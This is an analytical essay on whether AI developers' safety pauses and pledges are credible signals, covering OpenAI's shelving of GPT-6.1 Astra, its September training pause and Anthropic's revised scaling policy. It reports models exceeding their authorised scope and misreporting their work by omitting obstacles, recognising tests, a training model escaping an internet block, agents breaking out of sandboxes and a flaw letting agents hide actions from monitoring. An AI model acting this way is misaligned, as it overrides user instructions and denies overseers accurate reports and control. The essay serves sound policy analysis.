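On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra but gave up the extra sales that GPT-6.1 would have brought in until a replacement was ready. The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, about two and a half to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 was due. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the time, so if a new model would have raised sales by 5%, the delay cost roughly $120 million to $320 million.

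Outsiders could verify that GPT-6.1 was not released, but they could verify little about why. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, and that the original report did not identify those evaluations.

The defects would also have annoyed paying customers, who do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work. A developer with no interest in public safety might therefore have held the model back too. Mint reports that Jain also described a tension between making the model persist with difficult tasks and keeping it from unauthorised behaviour. Holding the model back may also have appealed to investors. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25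 trillion. If its restraint raised that valuation by 0.03%, the gain would exceed the sales lost in this estimate.

Promotion alone does not explain the decision well, though. The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and in it OpenAI described the new product as more deceptive than the old one. The decision is reasonable evidence that OpenAI had a standard that could block the release of a finished model.

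The shelving of GPT-6.1 is not evidence that GPT-6.2 met a higher standard. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-6.2 system card that both versions more often leave out obstacles they encountered when reporting on their work. This closely resembles one of the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, which makes good behaviour in those tests less informative. In one internal test, it exploited recent browser flaws in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

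OpenAI responded to the cyber risk with stricter default limits, and conceded that these make the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. Customers can check this by comparing which requests the models refuse, but they have no way to check whether OpenAI would have shelved GPT-6.2 too if it had not already missed a release date with GPT-6.1.

### Pausing and resuming training

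OpenAI's September pause came after a research model in training got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot on the 20th. Mint reports that monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models, and stopped all use of them with tools.

Training resumed on 1 October, so the pause lasted eleven days at most. It used up time on expensive computers and delayed later models, but OpenAI has not published the cost. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, dated 23 October, describes the offline environments OpenAI built and how it used AI agents to look for ways out of them. The agents found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines and to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

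Outsiders can check part of this account, because the maintainers of Brotli, a widely used compression tool, published a record of the flaw the agents found and released updated versions. The rest is harder to confirm. METR and Redwood Research reported separate weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

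A company might also pause after such an escape to avoid lawsuits, or because it could not trust its training results until it knew what had gone wrong. OpenAI's pause is better evidence that it took this failure seriously than that it would stop for a danger that had not yet caused an incident.

Anthropic's August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, said that the company had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted outside cyber evaluations. Anthropic gave up some training time, but outsiders cannot tell how much. It also announced an independent review with METR, which could make its account easier to check. But environments that reward cheating make products worse as well as more dangerous, so commercial self-interest could explain much of this pause too.

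### Anthropic's abandoned pledge

According to Attack of the Fanboy, Anthropic promised in 2023 not to train a new AI system unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. In CSET's terms, the company had tied its hands. It removed the promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, argued that it would not help if Anthropic stopped training.

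The new policy is more conditional. FoxxeLabs' *Anthropic Weakens Safety Commitments as Competitive Pressures Mount, While Cross-Industry Collaboration Advances* quotes its commitment to delay a potentially catastrophic system only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Outsiders can compare the two policies but cannot check what Anthropic believes about its lead.

Anthropic gave up some of its reputation for restraint by changing the policy, and regained the freedom to continue. The penalty seems to have been small, since its record share sale went ahead nine months later. Readers who had treated the original pledge as a costly signal overestimated how much withdrawing it would harm the company. Rosenstock (2023) had warned in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that statements of commitment signal ethical intent only if they reliably accompany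 ethical behaviour, and that costly signals may be incompatible with competitive success.

Competitive pressure is the obvious explanation for the change, but not the only one. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay defending the new policy, argues that AI changes so fast that binding commitments can force a company to do things that no longer help safety. By revising the policy publicly, the company also in effect admitted that it was abandoning its earlier promise, when a company that planned to break the promise quietly would have had good reason to leave the text alone.

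### When rivals doubt the warning

Anthropic's new condition makes its restraint depend on its competitors. In *Import AI 468*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) summarises a model of two firms that must each decide whether to stop racing towards a disaster. If the firms have little trust in each other, they always race and disaster is certain. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race until disaster strikes. Greater transparency can make things worse at first, because a firm that can quickly see whether its rival has stopped may wait for confirmation before stopping itself. Stopping becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

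*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) considers the case where firms also have private evidence of the danger. Each of two laboratories has its own warning system and decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Both may fall into a "hysteresis trap", where fear of losing their place in the race leads them to set their thresholds for action so high that even a compelling warning fails to produce a joint response.

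Selective disclosure adds to the problem. Suppose a laboratory will pause if it rates the danger at 6 out of 10 or higher, but suspects its rival of adding 2 points to every warning. The rival honestly reports a 7, and the laboratory treats it as a 5 and carries on. The rival could get it to pause by reporting a 9, but if the laboratory later discovered the exaggeration, it would discount the next warning even more.

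The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when rivals are close to verifying the evidence themselves. A laboratory that could rerun the test in the illustration would see the 7 and pause. But the information needed to repeat a test may also reveal how a model works or how to misuse it, so a developer may prefer to give access to an outside tester that both laboratories trust.
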